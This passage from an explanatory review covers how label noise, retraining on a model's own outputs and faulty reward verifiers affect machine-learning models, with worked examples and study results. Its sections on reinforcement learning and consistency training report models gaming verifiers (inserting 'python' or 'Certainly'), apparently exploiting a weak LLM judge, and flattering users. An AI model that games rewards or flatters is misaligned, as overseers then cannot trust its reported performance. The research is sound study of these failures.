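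Label noise sometimes lowers accuracy even on familiar data, where an ordinary test would reveal it. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, mislabelled 40% of a set of wildlife-camera images by swapping classes in a fixed pattern. With one training method, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 56.4% at familiar locations and from 51.3% to 30.9% at new ones. By contrast, Lu and Wang found that 25% noise did little harm in VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, even on an unfamiliar source.

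### Do methods built for shift help?

Some training methods are designed to find features that work across several kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches. Qiao and Low tested two of them, IRM and V-REx, on coloured digits with increasing label noise. Both kept much more of their accuracy on shifted data than ordinary training did, and they memorised less of the noise. Their penalties discourage the very confident predictions that memorising a label requires.

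The advantage did not carry over reliably to real images. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows waterbirds against water and land birds against land. Qiao and Low measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model classified worst. With 10% noise, this accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% for ordinary training and from 87.0% to 58.8% for IRM. Lu and Wang found much the same with 5,698 skin images divided by patients' age. With 25% of labels flipped, ordinary training reached 65.9% on unfamiliar age groups, and only one of seven existing alternatives did better, at 67.2%. Lu and Wang's own method reached 69.5% by combining predictions from several layers of the network, because the earlier layers fit less of the noise.

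Methods for cleaning noisy labels also have trouble when the inputs shift, because a correctly labelled example from an unfamiliar source can be as hard to fit as a mislabelled one. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, such a method classed most of the images from one source as noise. Cleaning the training data for an abusive-message filter could likewise remove correctly labelled messages written in dialect.

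Wang and colleagues instead compare each suspect example with examples from other sources. A photograph wrongly labelled "lion" may have the same colours as photographs of lions, but it won't resemble a sketch of a lion. With 40% noise on DomainNet, a large set of images in several styles, the comparison raised one method's accuracy on unfamiliar styles from 26.9% to 35.6%. But on the wildlife images with 20% noise, it lowered another method's accuracy at new locations from 45.0% to 43.2%.

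### A different objective or a hidden weakness?

A filter that has memorised noise relies on different features from one trained on clean labels, which is more than a loss of accuracy on today's messages. But its errors need not lean consistently in one direction. In the example with 100 irrelevant features, the shift made the filter miss abuse. The opposite shift would have raised the scores and made it flag harmless messages. If the site retrained the filter on the same messages with different accidental labelling mistakes, the filter would probably put weight on other irrelevant features and fail under other shifts. In the direction test, the one-sided errors after a single shift would look like a changed objective, even though the filter has no consistent tendency to miss abuse or to flag harmless messages.

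A shortcut is different because its errors stay consistent. A network that has learned to judge birds by their background will competently apply that rule and label waterbirds on land as "land birds". Qiao and Low's theorem describes how random noise can lead a model to learn such a rule even though the training target has not changed. Random errors can alter a learned objective in this way, as they may have done for the simulated robots whose reward models relied on the wrong feature. Qiao and Low suspect that this is less common in practice than in their simulations. Most image networks are first trained on large datasets, which gives them good features and leaves less time to memorise noise, and real shortcuts are not always easier to learn than the features that matter.

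## What happens when a model is retrained on data it helped to produce?

When a model helps to produce its own training data, its mistakes can enter the next training set labelled as correct. Retraining then repeats the mistakes and may make them worse. Having enough data from other sources limits the damage. Some of these feedback loops shift a model's behaviour steadily in one direction, while others only make it less accurate or less varied.

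### Three rounds of the message filter

Suppose the discussion site receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter hides all the abusive messages and 10% of the harmless ones. Nobody reviews hidden messages, so the site records them all as abusive. Each month it trains a new filter on the previous month's records alone and sets the threshold so that the new filter would hide 10% of the messages recorded as harmless.

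In the first month, the filter hides 900 of the 9,000 harmless messages, so only 8,100 are recorded as harmless. The next filter learns to hide messages like those 900, plus a tenth of messages like the other 8,100.

| Month | Harmless messages hidden | True false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate on the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 900 + 810 = 1,710 | 19% | 10% |
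| 3 | 1,710 + 729 = 2,439 | 27% | 10% |

By the tenth month, the filter would hide 65% of harmless messages, and the site's own records would still put the rate at 10%.

The example assumes that every filter ranks messages in the same order, so a higher threshold would undo the damage. But the site couldn't find that threshold from its records, so moderators would have to check a random sample of the hidden messages.

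### How far can a skew grow?

Fresh human labels limit this kind of loop. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) first train a model on a dataset labelled by people. In every later round, people label m new examples, the model labels another k, and a new model trains on everything gathered so far. The researchers track a skew, such as the gap between the share of pictures the model labels "female" and the share people label "female".

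The limit requires what they call consistent calibration. The label frequencies in a model's outputs must stay within a distance δ of those in its training data, whatever labels the loop has put there. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, then in every round

skew of the model's outputs ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the training data settle at a skew of B. The model adds at most δ, so its labels have a skew of up to B + δ, while new human labels have none. The model supplies a share k/(m + k) of the new data, so the skew stays at B only if B = (B + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives B = δk/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the formula, δ(m + k)/m. With four model labels for every human one, the skew of the model's labels can reach at most 5δ. With no new human labels, as in the filter example, the formula sets no limit.

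Calibration can conflict with accuracy. Taori and Hashimoto describe pictures of health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing visible distinguishes them. A model that labels every picture "nurse" is right 67% of the time. Answering "nurse" at random two thirds of the time lowers accuracy to 56% but preserves the original proportions of nurses and doctors in the new labels.

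In one set of experiments, retraining a model partly on its own labels did almost no harm when the first model was well calibrated. The data were small images in ten classes, and half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved by 1.6% because the dataset had grown tenfold. Networks that fit every training label tend to reproduce the label frequencies, even among images they can't tell apart. Memorisation can therefore stabilise a network during this kind of retraining, although it makes the network fragile under distribution shift.

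The loop did more harm with pictures of activities such as cooking. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% if the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% if it supplied half. Most of the skew towards "female" therefore came from the initial training, though the loop had little room to add to it. For activities with mostly male labels, the model's answers shifted further towards "male".

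With text, the outcome depended on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, and had it write 80% of the new data. When it picked words at random from the likeliest candidates, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion instead, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, beyond the predicted limit. With the same search, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. The share among human-written completions was 23%, so retraining enlarged this error too. Deliberately overfitting the model cut the final average number of quotation marks to 0.8, but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

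### When a wrong prediction becomes the record

In a hospital, a mistaken prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors who trust the model may switch the patient to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the prediction appears correct in the record.

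The study simulated this loop with about 31,000 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor followed it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death. If doctors always followed the model, its false-alarm rate rose with each update. A logistic regression that began with a false-alarm rate of 20% still ranked patients about as well as before, so the problem did not show in its AUROC, just as it would not show in the filter's records.

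The loop also reversed the benefit of retraining, which is usually recommended. With clean labels, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and then frozen, but it did worse when its mistakes became labels.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for ways to slow the decline, again assuming that every false alarm became a label. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than logistic regression when the false-alarm rate was high, because they could fit more of the corrupted labels. The threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false-alarm rate of 19%, but a stricter one with a rate of 9% gave better results in the long run. In a test with income data, frequent updates did no extra harm if the model kept training on its original data, but did considerable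 harm if new records replaced old ones.

Doctors who sometimes overrule the model offer better protection than a stricter threshold. The model degraded less when it started with a 20% false-alarm rate and doctors corrected a random half of its mistakes than when it started with a 10% rate and doctors corrected none. The majority rule for noisy labels helps to explain this. Suppose the model flags a group of patients whose true risk of death is 10%, and following its advice always leads to death. If doctors follow it a quarter of the time, 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 32.5% of the group die, and survival is still the most common label. If they follow it 60% of the time, 64% die, so the model's originally wrong prediction of death now fits the data best.

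The researchers tried three methods for finding wrong labels on a set of credit records, and none did better than chance at spotting labels that the model had corrupted. Discarding every new case that the model had flagged worked best for the intensive-care data, although it also throws away the correct warnings.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

A model's successful warnings distort the records used to retrain it, because they lead people to prevent the predicted outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how a new risk score trained on such records is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one.

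Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict patients' risk of dying, gives extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and retrains the model only on its latest records. Patients with a certain pattern of symptoms have a 40% risk of dying, which extra care reduces to 20%. The first model predicts 40%, so these patients get extra care and 20% of them die. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the extra care stops and the death rate returns to 40%. The next retraining would raise the prediction to 40% again, and the extra care would keep starting and stopping with each retraining.

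Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such loops with records from 130,000 intensive-care patients. They divided one hospital's data into ten periods, trained a model on each period to predict death, and applied it to the next as if it were in use. They changed the record from death to survival for some of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. They set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly did not flag.

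When only 5% of correct predictions led to a prevented death, a single retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Preventing half of the predicted deaths lowered that average only a little further, to 0.41. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

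These losses are surprisingly large, because removing 5% of the positive labels roughly at random should barely change how a model ranks patients. Some of the drop may therefore come from other parts of the simulation, such as the deaths the researchers added to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them low-risk.

A model can also contaminate the training data for a different model built later. In a second simulation, Vaid's team used a model that predicts kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, although its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. This model tended to overestimate risk, while the retrained models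 in the other simulation tended to underestimate it, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Excluding patients whom a prediction had affected, or marking them in the data, only partly corrected the problem.

The effects may be smaller in a real hospital system. Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after its introduction, so the system has probably changed the outcomes in the data it would be retrained on. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied 100 consecutive alerts and found that their most realistic simulated setting was the one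 in which about 10% of correctly predicted outcomes were prevented. They estimate that each retraining would lower the system's AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses would add up.

Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome before retraining. That would discard many of the contaminated labels, but also the genuine false alarms. Every remaining patient with an alert would have had a bad outcome, which could teach the model to overestimate risk. Researchers can't tell from the data which patients to remove, because they never observe what would have happened without the alert.

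### Updates that help

Automatic updating works well when the labels come from reliable outcomes rather than from a model's predictions. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used the records of 34,912 hospital patients with COVID-19, labelled by whether each patient was alive after 28 days. Survival rose from 77% among the patients used to develop and first test the models to 89% among later patients. They checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients at a time and recalibrated whenever the average error exceeded 0.03. For their main model, this reduced the overall calibration error from 0.119 to 0.016 and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

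A model can improve by training on its own labels. In *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Doak, Smith and Ingram, 2020), a model that detects ships in satellite images labelled new images and then retrained on them. When people had labelled only 5% to 10% of the images, self-labelling raised accuracy by about 10%. Unlabelled images still contain information, because they show which examples resemble each other. If one image in a cluster has a correct label, the model can extend that label to the rest.

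The same process spreads mistakes if the first labels are a poor guide to the clusters. In an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points, a different choice of starting examples lowered the final accuracy by about 15%. Doak and colleagues did not test how self-labelling performs when the meaning of the labels changes, as it would for the message filter when new slang appears.

### Training on generated text and images

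Language models and image generators learn from examples of text and images, and their own output can return as training data. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline that follows when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes their simplest case, in which each bell curve is fitted to samples from the one before. The variance eventually shrinks to zero, leaving a single point.

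The shrinkage comes from sampling. A finite sample tends to miss rare values, and a curve fitted to it by the standard maximum-likelihood method has, on average, 1 − 1/n times the variance of its source, where n is the sample size. With 100 samples per generation, the variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. A language model that went through the same process would lose unusual phrasings and rare facts before common ones.

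Collapse is much less of a threat if developers keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that it no longer occurs when each generation trains on the real data together with all the synthetic data so far. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates only an average, from samples with a fixed spread, and give the first model's expected squared error the value 1. After ten generations, each adding the same number of samples, the error would be

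- 10 if each generation trains only on the previous one's output
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55 if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data
- 0.1 if all of the added data are real.

The accumulated error never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. But after ten generations it is still about 15 times as high as with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes a similar objection to accumulation, that too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

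Part of the current dispute is therefore about what counts as collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, the test is whether errors grow without limit. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which considers models that train on one another's outputs, the test is whether a model's error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. The accumulating model in the calculation avoids collapse by the first test but not by the second. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a more pessimistic result by Dohmatob and colleagues, that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

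*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough proportion of real data. Changes to training can help when that proportion is low. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes a training method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-generated. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse.

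### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers also use a language model's own answers to make it more consistent. For example, the model may draft an answer, revise it and then train on the revision. This kind of training needs few or no human labels, but it favours whatever the model already does most often. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and trains on whichever behaviour is more common in each set of three answers. It would learn to flatter about 65% of the time. If it had started at 40%, it would drop to about 35%.

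In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on 108 language models, each of which they had deliberately given one of four faults.

| Fault before consistency training | Share of runs in which training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Harmful conduct across many subjects (emergent misalignment) | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how its work is graded | 63% |
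| Relying on an accidental cue in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% |

The largest changes came from a method that makes a model's activations on a leading question resemble those on a neutral version. It reduced the exploitation of grading flaws by 55 percentage points on average, but increased agreement with wrong answers by 19. The models had learned to agree with users from correctly labelled arithmetic problems. The user's answer was always correct in these problems, so "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fitted the data equally well, as "collect the coin" and "run to the right" had for the CoinRun agent.

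Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens erratic ones. The agreeable answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts to exploit the grading varied widely. A control experiment supports part of this explanation. The draft-and-revise method increased agreement with wrong answers by 7.8 points, but training on one answer per question, with no selection or revision, did not increase it. Training on unselected answers also reduced the exploitation of grading flaws, which means that much of the improvement came from training on self-generated text.

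The effect depended on the model as well as the fault. Consistency training increased agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points in base versions of the Llama models, but had almost no net effect on versions already trained to follow instructions. In exploratory runs, larger models exploited grading flaws more after the training, rather than less. The researchers planted every fault, so it is uncertain how often the same thing happens to faults that arise naturally.

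### Which loops have a direction?

A loop has a direction if repeated runs from the same start, with fresh samples, would change the model in the same way. False alarms recorded as truth have a direction because they can only add to the labels that caused them. The gender skew also has one, since it moves each activity towards its existing majority. Consistency training pushed the agreeable models the same way in most runs, but not all.

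Only some effects of model collapse have a predictable direction. The bell curve gets narrower nearly every time, but its centre drifts at random and typically ends up about one original standard deviation above or below the true average. A text generator in such a loop would reliably lose variety, but the opinions or style it settled on could depend on chance. In hospital records, prevented outcomes usually make risk look lower than it is, but the resulting errors can reverse when the warnings stop, and Vaid's simulations produced both overestimates and underestimates.

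The message filter and the hospital's logistic regression changed steadily in one direction mostly because their thresholds shifted, not because their objectives changed. The agreeable language models are a better candidate for a changed objective, because consistency training strengthened a habit of agreeing that already extended beyond the correct answers in their training data to wrong ones.

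## What do errors in the reward teach a model trained by reinforcement learning?

Errors in the reward can teach a model to give wrong answers if the errors follow a pattern that the model can find and repeat. Random errors mostly slow learning. The error rate before training is a poor predictor of which will happen, because the model's answers change during training and rare errors can become common.

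### Training against a verifier

To train a language model on mathematics or programming, developers often have it write several answers to the same question. A verifier (a program or another model) then gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics it usually compares the final result with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code on tests.

The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others in its group:

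advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

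A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail to reward a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that which kind a verifier tends to make depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Test suites for code tend to pass wrong programs, and some language models used as judges will approve an answer that is just a single colon.

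### Random errors and the sign of J

If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, one formula describes the average effect:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate. (This is the formula for noisy labels with rewards in place of labels.)

Suppose a verifier rewards 20% of wrong answers and fails to reward 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. If 40% of the answers in a group are right, the group's average reward is 0.48, which puts right answers 0.42 above the average and wrong ones 0.28 below it. Subtracting the average removes the constant 0.2, but the errors still shrink both distances to 70% of the 0.6 and 0.4 that a perfect verifier would give.

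Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. Let w be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case,

rate of change of w = −(learning rate) × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Only J can be negative here, so its sign determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear, and errors in the reward affect only how long this takes. If J is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and the model drifts in no consistent direction. If J is below zero, wrong answers receive more reward on average and eventually replace the right ones.

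Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
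| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results fit the three predictions well, with a striking change around J = 0. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. When training includes the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the theory predicts that it settles at a balance point that depends on J, and that the errors cause a permanent loss.

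False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, possibly because they spread the rewards more widely, and the equation divides J by that spread. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong ones produces widely spread rewards, which weakens the signal from the few right answers.

The effect of reward errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model went from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at worst.

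### Errors with a pattern

Real verifiers rarely err at random, since a program that misreads a format misreads it every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors with sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because these sums are easy to check without mistakes, they could add one error at a time to a perfect verifier and still measure how many sums the model really solved.

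Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were trained for 500 steps, with four answers to each maths problem. Some verifiers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that contained a symbol commonly used to format formulas, accepted results close to the correct one, or accepted any answer containing a chosen word. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved per attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
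|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses right answers with the formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

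Egashira and colleagues call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors caused delay, meaning that the model learned more slowly but ended near the score it reached with clean training. The delay could be long, since OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting answers in a particular format also caused only delay, because the models stopped using that format and then learned normally.

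When the verifier accepted near misses, the models' improvement plateaued. By about step 50, the models had learned to get close to the right answer, so the verifier was accepting nearly all of their wrong answers. Almost all the answers in a group then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. They still did much better than before training, because learning to get close to the right answer requires most of the same skills as getting it exactly right.

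False negatives can also teach a model odd writing habits. When the verifier rejected every answer in English but never rewarded a wrong result, Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended so differently

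Both words earned a reward regardless of the result, but the models associated them with different ways of answering. The models rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word, then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The models rewarded for "python" wrote a program, which they could not run, and then made up a result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse.

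Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain program code and almost none of those are correct, while 22% of its other answers are. If the verifier accepts every answer that contains code, those answers get an average reward of 1 and the others get 0.22. Training therefore replaces ordinary working with code. Once every answer contains code, all the rewards are equal, so training no longer moves the model back towards ordinary working. If the verifier instead accepted every answer that opened with a certain polite word, the model would learn to add the word but keep its ordinary working.

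To test this explanation, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
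| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases "To the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common at the start, so the verifier's initial error rates must have been similar. Yet one run levelled off at 0.68, while the other collapsed and the model repeated its instructions instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough that the model stopped using it before the reward could reinforce it.

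A stricter verifier can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance of the verifier that accepted near misses, so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The right result is in the middle of the accepted range when errors are allowed on both sides, but at the edge when they are allowed on only one, so training probably pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

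J is not a useful warning of collapse here, because a verifier that adds only false positives never rejects a right answer. Its J therefore can't fall below zero, so the theory of random errors would never predict a collapse. J also changes during training, starting close to 1 if the trigger is rare and falling towards 0 as the model learns to use the trigger.

The effect also depends on how often the error is rewarded. When writing "python" was wrongly rewarded only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the word at all. An already fine-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier did not harm it. The main outcomes were the same in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

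### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a working verifier can give wrong rewards if its reference answers are wrong. An earlier team had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong reference answers to maths problems performed within 5% of one trained on right answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original data listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match two forms of the same answer.

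Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and manual inspection to clean the whole set. They removed 16.4% of it and kept 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. A model trained on these problems scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

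The wrong reference answers were mistakes the base model already tended to make, so they were easy to learn, and the average reward during training was 149% higher than with right answers. The trained model's answers became shorter, and it solved fewer problems than the base model when both had several attempts. Training models on their own answers similarly entrenches their existing habits.

Still, the model did not learn to be wrong in general, and its accuracy on new problems ended up near that of the model rewarded for format alone. The theory of random errors predicts drift or collapse in this case, because a wrong reference makes the verifier reject every right answer, so J is zero or negative. The model probably avoided this because mistakes on thousands of different problems share no rule that it could apply to a new one, whereas "write the word python" can be followed on any problem.

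Zhu and Kang studied errors made by people in BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with database queries meant to answer them. One researcher proposed corrections to a random sample of 600 items and another checked them. In the end, they corrected 372 items, or 62%. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original items than on the corrected ones.

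That is a substantial loss, but small for data in which most references are wrong. Group comparison may explain why. If a model never produces the faulty query used as the reference, all its answers to that question receive zero reward, and the question has no effect on training. The model then learns mainly from the correct items, as if the dataset were smaller. A reference that repeats the model's own mistake does more harm, because the model can be rewarded for making it.

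### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the share of tests its programs passed. In their main experiment, they randomly chose some groups of answers and reversed every test result in them. The model scored 0.890 without noise. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the true difference could be between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8.

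Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild error. It turns every advantage in the group into its opposite, so at a rate of 20%, one group in five pushes the model the wrong way, and the net push is still 60% of its normal strength. The researchers also drew new errors each time a question came up, so no wrong answer earned rewards consistently. When they reversed the results of individual answers instead, a rate of just 10% lowered the best score by 3.6 points, although they ran this version only twice.

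Plesner and colleagues also used language models as judges, and found a problem that these flips do not capture. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. This suggests that the model was exploiting the judge, but Plesner and colleagues did not identify how, and they did only one training run with each judge.

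Gupta and Joshi argue that the optimistic and pessimistic studies mostly describe different errors, and the details of the studies support this. Random flips average out over many answers, while a wrong reference answer produces the same wrong verdict every time. At low error rates, the two groups of studies hardly conflict. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, having 10% wrong references lowered the score by 1.5 points, a loss that would fall within the uncertainty of Plesner's results.

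### Can a model learn from meaningless rewards?

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard test, after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. J is zero for random rewards, so the model should only have drifted. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards.

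Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the training algorithm limits how far a single update can change the model, and this limit happens to favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of program code. Another group argues that the limit's effect is too weak to explain the gains, and that they depend on how strong the model is before this training.

A third explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test in its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test that could not have been in its training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains. This is good evidence that MATH-500 scores overstate how much the Qwen model learned, though it doesn't explain how random rewards bring out what the model remembers. The dispute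 is a reason to distrust any claim of robustness to noise that rests on that model and test.

### Noise in human preferences

The people who choose between two chatbot answers also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. They flipped choices according to features such as the length of the answers. When they flipped 40% of the choices, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell from 68% to 52%, barely above guessing.

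Random flips at that rate would have left the better answer as the majority choice. These flips followed a rule, so nearly all the recorded choices were wrong for some kinds of pair, which changed the training target itself. Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates each pair's chance of being flipped and effectively reverses the choice when that chance is above one half, kept accuracy at about 71%. The test favoured this method because it used length, which was among the features that determined the flips.

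The flipped labels affected the model's own answers less consistently. On the same dataset, its answers beat those of the starting model 67% of the time with no added flips and 64% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. On another dataset, where the good and bad answers differed more, the rate fell from 87% to 27%. Evidently, on some datasets but not others, a model can lose its ability to rank answers without writing much worse ones.

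In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also reversed suspect choices, as part of a method that improved labels made by a language model. The language model first chose between answers in two well-known collections, one of conversations and one of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, reversed the ones with which it disagreed most strongly, and asked people to label some of the next most doubtful ones. After several rounds, they used the reward model to relabel each whole collection. A chatbot trained on the relabelled conversations beat the model it started from in 58.1% of comparisons, against 49.2% with the language model's original choices and 55.7% with human choices throughout. For summaries, the figures were 62.3%, 59.2% and 60.2%, in the same order. The human labels probably account for most of the improvement, because in a smaller test without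 any, five rounds of automatic cleaning raised the reward model's agreement with human choices only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

Reversing the preference labels that conflict with a reward model's scores can help only if most labels are sound and the conflicting ones are stray errors. If most labels wrongly favoured longer answers, a reward model trained on them would too, and the conflicting labels would be the few that favoured a good short answer. Reversing those would strengthen the bias towards length. It would also remove unusual but sincere preferences.

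### What the remedies can do

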